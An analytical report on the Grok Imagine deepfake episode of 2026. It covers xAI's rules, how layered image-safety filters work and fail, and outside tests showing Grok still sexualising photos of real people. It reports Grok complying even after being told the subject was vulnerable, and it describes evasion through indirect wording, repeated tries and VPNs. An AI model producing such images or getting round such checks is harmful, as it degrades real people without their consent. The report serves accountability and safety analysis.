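Around 19 March, people without a subscription found they could no longer use Grok Imagine on standalone Grok. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* reported that xAI had made no official statement apart from replies by Grok, some of which blamed "high demand". LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* includes a post saying an xAI employee had confirmed that the change would apply "in the near term" because the number of users had grown.

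xAI told the Canadian commissioner about the same restriction as one of its measures against forbidden images. It said that it had banned non-subscribers from making images and videos in the Imagine tab and had limited how much they could make in the Chat tab. So a free route remained, though a smaller one.

Both explanations could be true, but a shortage of computing capacity probably contributed to the change. CTech found paying subscribers complaining that xAI had cut their allowances too, some by as much as 80%. Lowering paying customers' limits saves computing power, but would not have been necessary to stop anonymous abusers. Some Reddit users nevertheless suspected that deepfakes and lawsuits had prompted the change.

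In April, after NBC reported on further images, X's safety team issued a broader statement. According to IBTimes UK, the team said that X bans explicit deepfakes made without consent and does not let anyone use "our tools to undress real people". Unlike the geoblock clause, the quoted words make no exception for countries where such images are legal, and they are not limited to @Grok. But they set a rule for users, which is a weaker promise than the editing clause's commitment that the software itself would refuse. It is also unclear whether "our tools" includes standalone Grok, because the statement came from X and standalone Grok belongs to xAI.

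The companies made further commitments to the Canadian commissioner, who published them on 11 June. They agreed to annual audits by an independent third party, regular monitoring for sexualised deepfakes and quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards worked. They refused to suspend Grok Imagine while they had yet to show that the safeguards were sufficient.

### What users could still make

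Throughout this period xAI continued to permit sexual pictures of invented adults. Musk's standard allows upper-body nudity, as in R-rated films, when a user has switched on the adult-content mode. RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship* adds that he meant the R-rated films on Apple TV and that he excluded real people. In the United States, children under 17 need an accompanying adult to see an R-rated film.

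xAI's terms of service are looser. IBTimes UK reports that they warn that the system may generate "sexual situations", while forbidding people to use it for "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity". The terms fit the product better than Musk's comparison does, since researchers had already recovered videos of sexual acts made with Grok Imagine.

By the end of April, the companies' public rules allowed sexual images of invented adults. They prohibited sexual images of children, pornographic images of real people, and the use of the companies' tools to undress real people. The only specific ban on pictures generated from text that merely showed a real adult in revealing clothes applied on X, and only where the picture was illegal.

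The rules allow, for example, a picture of an invented woman sunbathing topless, provided she is clearly an adult and local law permits such pictures. The restrictions on images of real people do not apply, and the picture meets Musk's standard.

A request for a picture of a named film star in a bikini is harder to judge. If the user supplies no photo, the editing clause does not apply. @Grok and Grok on X should refuse the request in a country where such pictures are illegal, but may fulfil it elsewhere. On standalone Grok, the relevant rule is xAI's ban on showing people "in a pornographic manner", which an ordinary swimwear picture probably does not break. The April statement does not clearly forbid the picture either, because it is not explicit and the user has not undressed anyone in a photo. Musk's standard would rule out a naked picture of the star, since it permits nudity only for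 imaginary people.

At least until April, whether the pledge required Grok to refuse to replace a neighbour's clothes with underwear in a holiday photo depended on where the user made the request. For requests to @Grok, the editing clause required a refusal in every country, even for subscribers. For Grok on X, the pledge required a refusal only where the picture was illegal, and only if "generate" includes editing. For standalone Grok, it did not require one. The April statement prohibits the edit on all three services, if "our tools" includes xAI's.

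The editing clause also makes no exception for consent. A woman who tags @Grok under her own photo and asks to see herself in a bikini should get the same refusal as a stranger making the same request. The rule is blunt, but @Grok can apply it without checking consent, which the companies have no way to do.

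## How an image generator blocks sexual images of real people

A rule that applies regardless of consent is easier to automate, but software still has to recognise a forbidden request or picture. Companies therefore run several checks in a row, so that one may catch what another has missed. xAI described its checks to the Canadian commissioner only in outline, but OpenAI has published fuller descriptions and test results for its own image generators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a typical sequence, from filtering the training data to inspecting the finished image. The table adds the model's own refusal and a check before publication.

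| Point | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Captioned pictures | A collection without the unwanted kind | Some unwanted pictures stay in, or the model combines things it learned separately |
| Request check | The user's text | Pass or block | It misses a forbidden request in ordinary words, or blocks a harmless one |
| Person check | An uploaded photo or a name | A label such as "photorealistic adult" | It gets the age wrong, or does not recognise an obscure person |
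| Model's refusal | The whole request | A picture, a safer picture or a refusal | It treats similar requests differently |
| Image check | The finished picture | Show or block | It misjudges borderline clothing, age or likeness |
| Publication check | A picture that someone is about to post or share | Publish or hold back | It recognises only known pictures, or repeats an earlier mistake |

OpenAI also examines the uploaded photo and the request together. This matters for nudification because only the combination shows that someone wants to undress the person in the picture. An ordinary portrait is harmless on its own, and a request about clothes may be too.

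### Filtering the training data

Removing a kind of picture from the training data is hard to do thoroughly, because general-purpose datasets are huge and contain many images that nobody chose to include. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate imagery or known child sexual abuse material in several of them.

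*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter approach, removing all images of children from the training data. Child-safety groups recommend this for collections that also contain adult sexual material, because a model can combine children and sex even if its training data included no images of abuse. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found 94% of the images of children. In a collection of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions.

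The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM. With a filtered model, a user needed at most 12 prompts to be very likely to get such a picture, though the children looked at least six years older than those from an unfiltered model. Further training on 1,000 pictures of children removed nearly all the protection. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection for models that a company keeps private and none for models that anyone can download and alter. Filtering also made the models worse at generating pictures of playgrounds.

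Filtering the training data protects adults even less. If a developer removes all images of adults, the model can't draw people, and a developer that wants to offer nudity of invented adults can't remove nudity. Such a model will therefore learn what both real people and naked bodies look like, and later checks have to stop it from combining the two.

### Checking the request

The simplest way to check a request is to search it for forbidden words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of test prompts for image generators, comes with word lists that include 202 terms for political figures and 21 for explicit pornography. Searching for listed words is fast and takes little computing power, but it can't detect what a sentence means.

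A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. The flag depends on a threshold, and lowering it catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

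*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) measured this trade-off for three text filters. NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, caught 72% of harmful prompts in standard American English but also flagged 16% of harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation model flagged only 0.2% of the harmless prompts but caught just 30% of the harmful ones. LatentGuard caught 37% of the harmful prompts and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm, so these aren't the rates for sexual requests, but they show how much a text filter can miss.

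### Detecting a real person

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each uploaded image as showing a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or no photorealistic person. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it found 99% of the photorealistic people, but about one in ten of the images it labelled as showing a photorealistic person did not show one.

Age was harder to classify. The classifier correctly labelled 97% of the children, but a fifth of the images it labelled "child" belonged in another category, and it recognised only 78% of the adults as adults. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

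Photorealistic images can show invented people, and a convincing synthetic portrait should get the same "photorealistic" label as a holiday photo. For uploads, a company can avoid this problem by treating every photorealistic person as real and refusing to undress any of them. It would wrongly refuse some edits of invented people, but it would never need to identify anyone.

A request without a photo is harder to block, because the software has to recognise a likeness from a name or description. OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures in its older DALL·E models. In March 2025 it began to allow images of adult public figures, with the same safeguards it used for uploaded photos, and let them opt out. A company could also compare the face in the finished image with a database of famous faces, which might catch a likeness that the request didn't name. But this check would still miss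 private people and would sometimes flag a lookalike.

### Why allowing nudity makes the task harder

OpenAI aims to block all erotic images and has extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes. If its software fails to detect that a person is real, the general ban can still block the image, but Grok's Spicy mode has no such ban.

Suppose software recognises 95% of sexual images and 80% of real people. A service that bans all sexual images would block 95% of those that show real people. If it bans only sexual images of real people, the software must recognise both that the image is sexual and that the person is real. If the errors are independent, the service would block 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of these images, and the share that gets through would rise from 5% to 24%.

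The best evidence of whether someone in a picture is real often comes from what the user supplied, such as an uploaded photo. A check that examines only the finished picture lacks this evidence, so a service that allows nudity needs to pass it to the check. When xAI introduced Spicy mode, outsiders could not tell how it handled this. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that users found videos with nudity slightly tricky to make but not impossible, and that the safeguards were unclear.

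### Refusing, inspecting and publishing

The model itself can refuse a request or answer it with something harmless. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the generator's standard mode with a "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures. On prompts OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images, 22% of the standard mode's pictures broke the rules, against 6.7% in thinking mode. These figures cover violence and other harms as well as sex, and were measured before any filter blocked pictures.

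For sexual images, OpenAI's newer generator, Images 2.5, still relies heavily on blocking. In tests, only 10% to 15% of prompts in the sexual category led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest. An unsafe image got through for 0.52% of prompts with one version of the model and 1.04% with another, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, and the percentages would fit one, two and four images in a test of 193 prompts.

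A company can run a last check when someone posts or shares a picture. One common tool is a hash, a short code computed from an image file, which the company can compare with the codes of known abuse images. This works well for old material that people upload again, but not for newly generated pictures, whose codes are not yet on file. Finding new child sexual abuse material requires a classifier, and fewer than five are commercially available, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*.

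The @Grok account posts a picture as soon as it has made it, which leaves little opportunity for a separate check before publication. On standalone Grok, xAI could apply a stricter check when a user creates a public link. The commissioner's summary of xAI's safeguards doesn't mention such a check, though it is not exhaustive.

### How many images pass two checks

In a made-up example, users send 10,000 forbidden requests. The request check misses 20% of them, so 2,000 get through and produce one image each. The image check, working alone, would miss 10% of forbidden images. If the two checks' misses are independent, it also misses 10% of these 2,000, and 200 images reach users.

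The misses may instead be correlated, because a case that is hard for one check is often hard for the other. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between misses, the share that passes both checks is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, so 800 images pass. That is four times as many, although neither check has become worse on its own. In the worst case, the request check misses everything that the image check would miss, so 1,000 images pass and the request check adds no protection.

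Users can also try again. Creţu and colleagues give the chance that at least one of n independent tries succeeds as 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the chance that a single try succeeds. If 2% of forbidden requests succeed, a user needs 35 tries for a better than even chance of getting an image. If 8% succeed, the user needs nine. A filter that misses few requests therefore gives much less protection against a persistent user, unless the company limits or suspends the account.

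In Images 2.0, misses by the request check and the image check were only weakly correlated. An automated grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 images from the standard mode broke the rules. The request check missed 156 of these, the image check missed 87, and both missed 27. If the misses had been independent, both checks would have missed about 20 (156 × 87 ÷ 685). In thinking mode, both missed 58 of 464 forbidden images, compared with 56 expected if the misses were independent. The correlation was roughly 0.08 in the standard mode and lower in thinking mode.

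This is encouraging, but the true correlation could be higher. The test counts only images that the grader recognised as forbidden, so it would leave out any that the grader and all the checks missed. Checks could also miss the same images because they come from the same supplier. In 2025 OpenAI ran the same CSAM classifier, from the child-safety organisation Thorn, on both uploads and finished images, so a kind of picture that the classifier doesn't recognise could pass both checks.

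### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that users also send a million harmless requests, and that each check wrongly blocks 1% of them. If these errors are independent, the two checks together block 19,900 harmless requests, about twice the number of forbidden requests they stop. Most of the blocked requests are therefore harmless.

Filters wrongly flag prompts from some groups of users more often than others. Kim and colleagues had an AI model rewrite prompts in five English dialects and confirmed, by translating them back, that the meaning had hardly changed. NSFW-T's false-alarm rate rose from 16% for standard American English to 32% for African American Vernacular English and 44% for Chicano English, but it fell for Jamaican English. Training the filter on equal numbers of examples from each variety removed the disparity.

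OpenAI's 2025 addendum gives figures for erotic content. On 364 human-written test cases, the external filters alone gave a safe result 97.1% of the time and served 91.2% of the harmless requests. When the chat model could also refuse, safe results rose to 97.9%, a gain of about three cases at most, but the share of harmless requests served fell to 88.4%.

Those test cases were deliberately difficult. On prompts that reflected everyday use, across all categories, OpenAI's system refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests, even when the chat model's refusals were included. Wrongly blocking a request usually deprives a user of one picture, whereas missing a nudification can lead to the victim losing a job. For edits of uploaded photos, it is therefore reasonable to block many harmless requests to prevent one nudification.

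### Protecting a photo before anyone edits it

Companies control all of these checks, but some researchers have tried to let people protect their own pictures by adding noise that is hard to see but disrupts AI editing. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods against nudification. It used pictures of 648 synthetic adults in everyday clothes, so the test exposed no real person.

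The main score runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 minus the average of a nudity detector's result, which is 0 or 1, and a measure of exposed skin. A higher score means a less sexualised result. Photos without protection scored 0.489 in the basic test.

Only a method called AdvPaint worked well, scoring 0.951, and only when the part of the photo it was set to protect exactly matched the part the attacker edited, which the photo's owner can't know in advance. As the mismatch grew, the score fell to 0.739, then 0.457 and finally 0.283. A small mismatch still left considerable protection, since unprotected photos scored only 0.146 under the edit for which AdvPaint scored 0.739. Even with an exact match, PhotoGuard scored 0.328 and DiffusionGuard 0.420, both worse than no protection. The fourth method, DiffVax, scored 0.641 with an exact match but left obvious noise on the photo.

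The main score leaves out one possible benefit. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard reduced a face-recognition score from 0.60 to about 0.10, so the edited pictures looked less like the original person, at least to software. Qiwei and colleagues don't consider this sufficient if the body remains sexualised. It might still reduce the harm from being recognised, although a software score doesn't show whether a coworker would recognise the face.

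Such methods looked better in earlier studies, partly because those studies tested harmless edits such as a new background. They also measured how much the protection changed the edited picture's pixels, which had almost no relation to whether it prevented nudity.

All the attacks in BODYBENCH used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model that anyone can download. Researchers had designed the protections for that model. AdvPaint depends on detailed knowledge of how that model works internally, so its results may not carry over to Grok Imagine. Added noise also cannot protect copies of a photo that other people have already saved.

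### The checks xAI described

xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had filtered both requests and finished images before the crisis, using classifiers that looked for keywords such as "child". It also moderated content and used hash lists of known CSAM, including the database of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These safeguards cover several points in the sequence, but the specific examples all concern children. None of them explains how Grok would have known that an adult in a photo was real.

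xAI's privacy assessment had recognised that people might use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its filters, it relied on limiting how many requests people could send without logging in, so that abusers would be more likely to have accounts it could ban. The company rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. According to the commissioner, it had not considered that large numbers of users might make them. At that scale even good filters let many images through, since a 1% miss rate means 10,000 images for every million forbidden requests.

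After the crisis began, xAI introduced blocks on 8 and 14 January and also refined its moderation classifiers. It later told the commissioner that it had improved its detection of minors, updated its real-time monitoring and become better at rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing. Checking for clothing edits is a sensible shortcut because it can work without establishing whether the person is real, but it will probably sometimes block harmless requests, such as changing a coat.

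xAI was also developing and testing a system that would take the context of a request into account. This may resemble OpenAI's joint check of photo and request, although "context" could also mean the earlier messages in a conversation.

In March 2026 X Corp. said the measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that the company had not given the original number of violations. AI Forensics had found a larger fall by mid-January in the share of @Grok images that were revealing, but the two figures measure different things, and better detection may have increased the number of violations that X Corp. recorded. xAI supplied no figures on how well its measures worked for standalone Grok. In June the commissioner concluded that the companies had not yet shown that their safeguards worked.

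## Tests of Grok's safeguards from January to May 2026

xAI published no failure rates for Grok, so in the months after the January pledge most of the public evidence about its safeguards came from outsiders. Some reporters uploaded photos of themselves and asked for sexualised versions. Others looked for sexual images that users had already made and posted.

### Making images and searching for them

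A tester chooses the photo, the wording of the prompt, the date and the service. If Grok produces a forbidden image, the test shows that the safeguard can fail under those conditions, but not that anyone else has exploited the weakness. The people in the photos have usually agreed to take part, but the test is still valid because the pledge's ban on editing makes no exception for consent.

A search for posted images can show that people got such pictures and shared them, but it misses the requests that Grok refused and the pictures that users kept to themselves. It also may not show when a picture was made. An image posted in April could date from December, before the safeguards changed.

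Neither method can measure the share of all forbidden requests that produce a forbidden image. That would require a random sample of all user requests, including refused ones, and only the companies have those records. A hundred images found on X might have come from a thousand requests or ten million. Testers who make their own images choose their own requests, and they may keep trying until one gets past even a good filter. One successful attempt is therefore weak evidence of how often a filter fails, unless the tester also reports the unsuccessful ones.

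### The first week after the pledge

On 16 January, two days after X announced its restrictions, the Guardian reported that its reporters had turned photos of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. Diciu's *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* identifies the tool as Grok's standalone app. The reporters also posted such material on X, where anyone with an account could view it within seconds, and saw no sign of moderation. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) quotes the article in a case that the Dutch nonprofit Offlimits brought against xAI and X.

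The Guardian tested two safeguards, one on making the video and one on publishing it, and neither stopped its reporters. The publishing result is less certain, because X might have removed the video later. Neither result clearly broke the pledge, which did not cover image-making on standalone Grok and prioritised removing nudity. The video is harder to reconcile with xAI's later statement to the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its block on sexualised deepfakes to standalone Grok on 14 January, unless a bikini video isn't explicit enough to count as a sexualised deepfake.

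Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, was already testing Grok when X announced the pledge. Its testers used accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17 and tried the app, the website and the @Grok account. The organisation's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) says that on 15 January it was still "relatively easy" to get revealing deepfakes from Grok with a free account. It gives no success rate and doesn't say which of the three services produced the images. The testers avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know, so the finding gives some indication of what an ordinary user could do.

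Common Sense Media also found that Grok generated sexualised images in Kids Mode, a setting meant to restrict what children see. This is a serious failure to protect young users, but Common Sense Media doesn't say that the images showed real people, so it is a different failure from letting users sexualise someone's photo.

### Reuters' two rounds of requests

Reuters' test was the most informative because Reuters counted its attempts. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave the Grok chatbot photos of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round on 27 and 28 January.

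The reporters made up stories in which the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, they warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In one exchange, a reporter told Grok that the man in the photo had suffered abuse as a child and, later, that he had seen the pictures and was crying. Grok kept producing sexualised images of him.

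xAI and X Corp. have no process for establishing consent, but in this test they didn't need one. The user had typed the answer into the request, and a check that reads text could have acted on it without identifying anybody or judging whether the photo showed a real person.

The published figures don't show whether the warnings made any difference, because Reuters gives the number of warnings only for the successful requests. If none of the ten unsuccessful requests in the first round mentioned vulnerability, Grok complied every time it received such a warning. If all ten did, it complied 31 times out of 41, or 76%. Both rates are high, but only the second would suggest that the warnings had any effect.

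The unsuccessful requests are also poor evidence that the safeguards were working. Reuters made 24 such requests over the two rounds but received only seven messages describing a request as inappropriate. In other cases the chatbot gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. Drawing an invented person could be a deliberate safeguard, since a model can be trained to respond to a forbidden request with a harmless picture. A generic error could be a hidden refusal or a fault.

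The lower rate in the later round is compatible with a modest improvement in Grok but doesn't establish one. Reuters could not tell whether it reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap this wide would still appear at least one time in ten. That calculation treats every request as independent, but some were follow-ups in the same conversation, which makes a gap this wide even more likely to occur by chance.

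Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images, and they typically added a warning about consent. The comparison shows that refusing such requests was technically possible in January 2026. Reuters reported no harmless requests for comparison, so the results don't show whether the three chatbots would also have refused ordinary changes of clothes.

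The 82% and 67% figures also don't apply to Grok's users in general. Few abusers say that their victim has been abused before, and a request that doesn't mention this might succeed more often. On the other hand, the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which Grok may have blocked more reliably. The figures also aren't comparable with Reuters' lower rate from early January, which came from watching strangers' public requests on X. The new test does rule out the possibility that Grok stopped nearly all requests of this kind. If its filter had missed only 2% of them, the reporters could have expected about one image from their first 55 requests.

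xAI and X did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, including what they had changed between the two rounds. xAI repeatedly sent the message "Legacy Media Lies". Meta said its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate imagery, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring use. Alphabet did not reply.

### Tests after the stricter safeguards of 20 January

In March, lawyers for xAI and X wrote to Offlimits that "as of at least 20 January 2026" the companies had restricted images of real people "in revealing attire" worldwide, so the tests can be sorted by whether they took place before or after that date. According to the letter, which the Amsterdam District Court quotes, the restrictions applied to the @Grok account, Grok on X and Grok.com. This claim goes well beyond the pledge. It has no exception for countries where such pictures are legal, and it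 covers revealing clothes, so xAI can't dismiss a later bikini picture as too mild to count.

Reuters' second round came a week after that date, as did a CBS News test on Monday 26 January, with a reporter who had consented. CBS News reported in *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) that Grok produced pictures of the reporter in transparent bikinis, both through the tool for verified users on X and in the free standalone app. CBS used a device in Britain and repeated the test through a virtual private network, which made the connection appear to come from Belgium or the United States. The app complied each time. CBS doesn't say how many requests it made, but the results from three locations suggest that no geoblock was stopping these edits, at least in the app.

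The chatbot also generated an explanation that it had treated the request as "fictional/fun image editing" because it had not identified the person in the photo. This isn't reliable evidence of xAI's rules, just as the apology in early January wasn't reliable evidence of the company's intentions. If it does describe how Grok handled uploads, though, the rule was the wrong way round, because it would give the least protection to private people, whom the software is least likely to recognise. xAI's reply to CBS News was again "Legacy media lies".

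Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) relays a report from the start of February by The Verge, a technology news site, in which a male journalist tested Grok with photos of himself. Grok generated images of him in bikinis, fetish gear and a series of sexual positions through its app, its website and the chatbot on X. It "rarely resisted", although it sometimes returned a blurred picture. One image showed visible genitals that he had not asked for, which only a check of the finished picture, rather than the wording of the request, could have caught.

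The website did not require an account, which weakened xAI's plan to deter abusers by banning their accounts.

This test used a journalist's photos of himself, so it cannot show how Grok treats women, although headlines about it suggested that Grok now protected women but not men. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026), which covered the test on 3 February, says more cautiously in its text that Grok appeared to have stopped removing women's clothing in some cases. A difference is plausible because most of the January complaints concerned women, and filters tuned on those requests might miss the same request about a man. Reuters' reporters included three women, and Grok put at least one woman in a bikini for the reporters, but Reuters doesn't break down its results by sex or say in which round that happened.

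Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026) records that these three Brazilian bodies also ran preliminary tests, which they said on 11 February pointed to continued generation and circulation of sexual material. X had told them that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, according to Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*. Those figures cover what X did after people had made the images, so they don't show that Grok had become less likely to make them.

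### The Dutch test of 9 March

xAI's side engaged with a test in any detail only once, in an exchange between the companies' lawyers and Offlimits. In a letter of 6 March, the lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted non-consensual intimate imagery of identifiable people. At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits replied that its own tests had shown otherwise. The lawyers wrote the same day to ask which account and tool Offlimits had used, what it had typed, when, and with what result.

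This was a reasonable request, since engineers can hardly fix a flaw they can't reproduce. It would have been more persuasive if xAI had asked Reuters similar questions in January instead of sending a slogan. Offlimits ran further tests after the meeting and sent examples on 11 March. In one, Grok had turned a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. Offlimits said that such material was easy to make with both free and paid accounts.

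Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes the test as a courtroom demonstration on 9 March, but the hearing took place on 12 March and the evidence consisted of screenshots. The companies did not dispute Offlimits' statement that Grok had made the video without checking for consent. According to Cyprus Mail, they argued at the hearing that xAI could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did.

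The judge saw a contradiction in the companies' position, at least over child sexual abuse material. They maintained that their measures made it impossible to generate such material, but also that a complete guarantee was technically impossible. The second claim is generally right, because every filter misses something. The judge also asked why the measures seemed to leave out the standalone app. If they did, that might explain why CBS News succeeded with the app in January, but not why The Verge succeeded with the website and the chatbot on X, both of which the lawyers' letter covered.

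A single video is weak evidence of how often Grok failed in March, but it is enough to refute the companies' categorical denial.

### Images that users had posted

In April, NBC News reviewed images posted to X. IBTimes UK describes the NBC report as similar to WIRED's June review of Grok.com, but gives no figures for it. X's safety team responded that month by stating that X bans sexualised deepfakes.

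That response restated the rule, but NBC's report was about whether people were getting round it. Images on X also involve X's moderation, a safeguard that most of the other tests never reached. For a sexual deepfake to remain in public view, some tool must have made it, a user must have posted it and X's moderation must have missed it or not yet acted. A search can establish the last two steps with some confidence. It is harder to establish which tool made the image, and when, because a user can make a picture with one company's software and post it on another's network, or post one that is months old.

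The review is still valuable because it concerns what users did. Reporters who edit their own photos can't show that anyone outside the newsroom was still doing the same. The only comparable evidence from the weeks after the pledge is the user conversations that AI Forensics analysed in January, as Desmarais reported.

### Improvement on X and failure in private

Most of the apparent conflict between the good news and the bad disappears once the evidence is sorted by service.

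| Service | Evidence of improvement | Tests that still produced sexualised images |
|---|---|---|
| @Grok account | Falling share of revealing images (AI Forensics); no repeat of the January flood (Reuters) | None that clearly names this service |
| Grok on X | None measured | The Verge; probably CBS News |
| Standalone Grok | None measured | The Guardian; CBS News; The Verge |
| Service not specified | A lower success rate in the second round, possibly by chance (Reuters) | Reuters; Common Sense Media; the Brazilian authorities; Offlimits |

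The @Grok account appears to have improved. AI Forensics measured the fall in revealing images by mid-January, and Reuters reported about three weeks later that the public account was no longer producing them on the same scale. The one possible exception is in CBS News's report, where "verified X users" could refer to people using the @Grok account, which X had limited to subscribers, or the private chatbot inside X. If it refers to the account, CBS found X breaking the ban on editing less than two weeks after announcing it.

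This was the most valuable place to improve, because @Grok's images are public at once. But users could still easily post images from the private tools on X. The Amsterdam District Court notes that Grok has a "Share on X" button for the images it makes, and the Guardian showed in January that a video from the standalone app could be posted on X unhindered. Humiliating someone in public now took an extra step, which probably discouraged casual users, who had joined in because it took a single reply, more than determined ones.

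For the private services, there is much stronger evidence that the safeguards failed than that they improved. Several organisations, working separately and with different photos, got sexualised images of real people after the date when xAI's lawyers said the worldwide restrictions were in place. X Corp. said in March that violations had fallen, but this doesn't outweigh the test results because the company didn't say what number they had fallen from.

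In late January, Reuters' second round of tests found that the private tools failed to block one kind of request two-thirds of the time. The later evidence consists of individual cases in which requests succeeded and images of uncertain origin, so it doesn't show how often the tools failed by the spring. xAI also cut back free use of Grok Imagine in March, which will have reduced the number of people making requests regardless of any change in the filters. By May, Grok may have been refusing far more of these requests than in January, or about as many.

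## What WIRED found on Grok.com in June 2026

For a report published on 11 June 2026, Matt Burgess of WIRED searched Grok.com pages on which users had made their Grok Imagine creations public, so there is little doubt which tool made them. When NBC News searched X in April, it was hard to tell which company's software had made a given picture. IBTimes UK relayed WIRED's findings on 12 June, and technology sites in several other languages covered them that week, some carelessly.

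### What the links showed

WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok Imagine links. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, including some of celebrities and at least one of US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Users had posted some of the links on X, in some cases only days before the report.

According to IBTimes UK, some items contained full nudity or sexual acts, while others showed women as the captives of a giant man. Some were animated or obviously artificial, and others were photorealistic. Ocasio-Cortez appeared partly clothed in a captivity scene. In *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos*, an article for the Brazilian site Canaltech, Salvatico (2026) includes her among the women shown in simulated nudity, but IBTimes UK's description is more specific and so more likely to be right.

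The difference affects which rules the items broke. Nude pictures of real women and videos of them in sexual acts plainly violate xAI's ban on showing people "in a pornographic manner". A captivity scene in which the woman keeps some of her clothes on is degrading and has an obvious sexual purpose, but a nudity filter may not block it, and a lawyer could dispute whether it is "pornographic".

It is also unclear how many of the dozens of images and videos were deepfakes. IBTimes UK describes all of them as non-consensual. But Social Media Today quotes WIRED's report as saying that dozens of links led to sexualised images and videos, "including those created without the subject's consent", which implies that only some were deepfakes. This is probably accurate, because WIRED also found explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic.

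Some of those women may still have been real, since a reporter wouldn't recognise somebody's former classmate. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, notes that the problem extends far beyond celebrities. WIRED's report is about famous women partly because they are the only victims a stranger looking through links can identify.

### When users made the images

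Grok.com doesn't show when users made their images, so the June report isn't proof that any particular item was new. Grok Imagine had been available since July 2025, and xAI's lawyers say the worldwide restrictions on revealing images of real people were in place by 20 January 2026. More than half of the time between the tool's launch and WIRED's report came before that date. A user could have made a video in autumn 2025 and left it on Grok.com until somebody posted the link on X in June.

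One of the videos on X showed Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini. *Live Coverage*, Harrison Dupré's timeline for the news site Futurism, reports that St. Clair had already complained of Grok deepfakes by 5 January. The video could come from that first wave or from the week of WIRED's report.

"After the pledge" is also imprecise. Harrison Dupré writes that on 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions, WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge were reporting that standalone Grok still made photorealistic nude images of real people. An image made that day would come after the pledge but would not contradict the letter, because the lawyers vouched only for the period from 20 January.

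There is some evidence that at least part of the material was new. Some of the links had appeared on X within days of the report, and people often share a picture soon after making it. Standalone Grok had also produced sexualised images of real people in tests up to March. IBTimes UK says users often avoided explicit terms and described what they wanted indirectly, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. Indirect wording is weaker evidence and can't date an image, because Grok also had filters before January and xAI was already blaming "adversarial users" for evading them.

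Users therefore probably made some of the items after the restrictions took effect, but the links alone don't prove it. Running the same prompts through Grok in June would have shown more directly what the tool could still do, but IBTimes UK describes such tests only for rival chatbots. xAI presumably has records of when users made each item and could have settled the question by releasing the dates.

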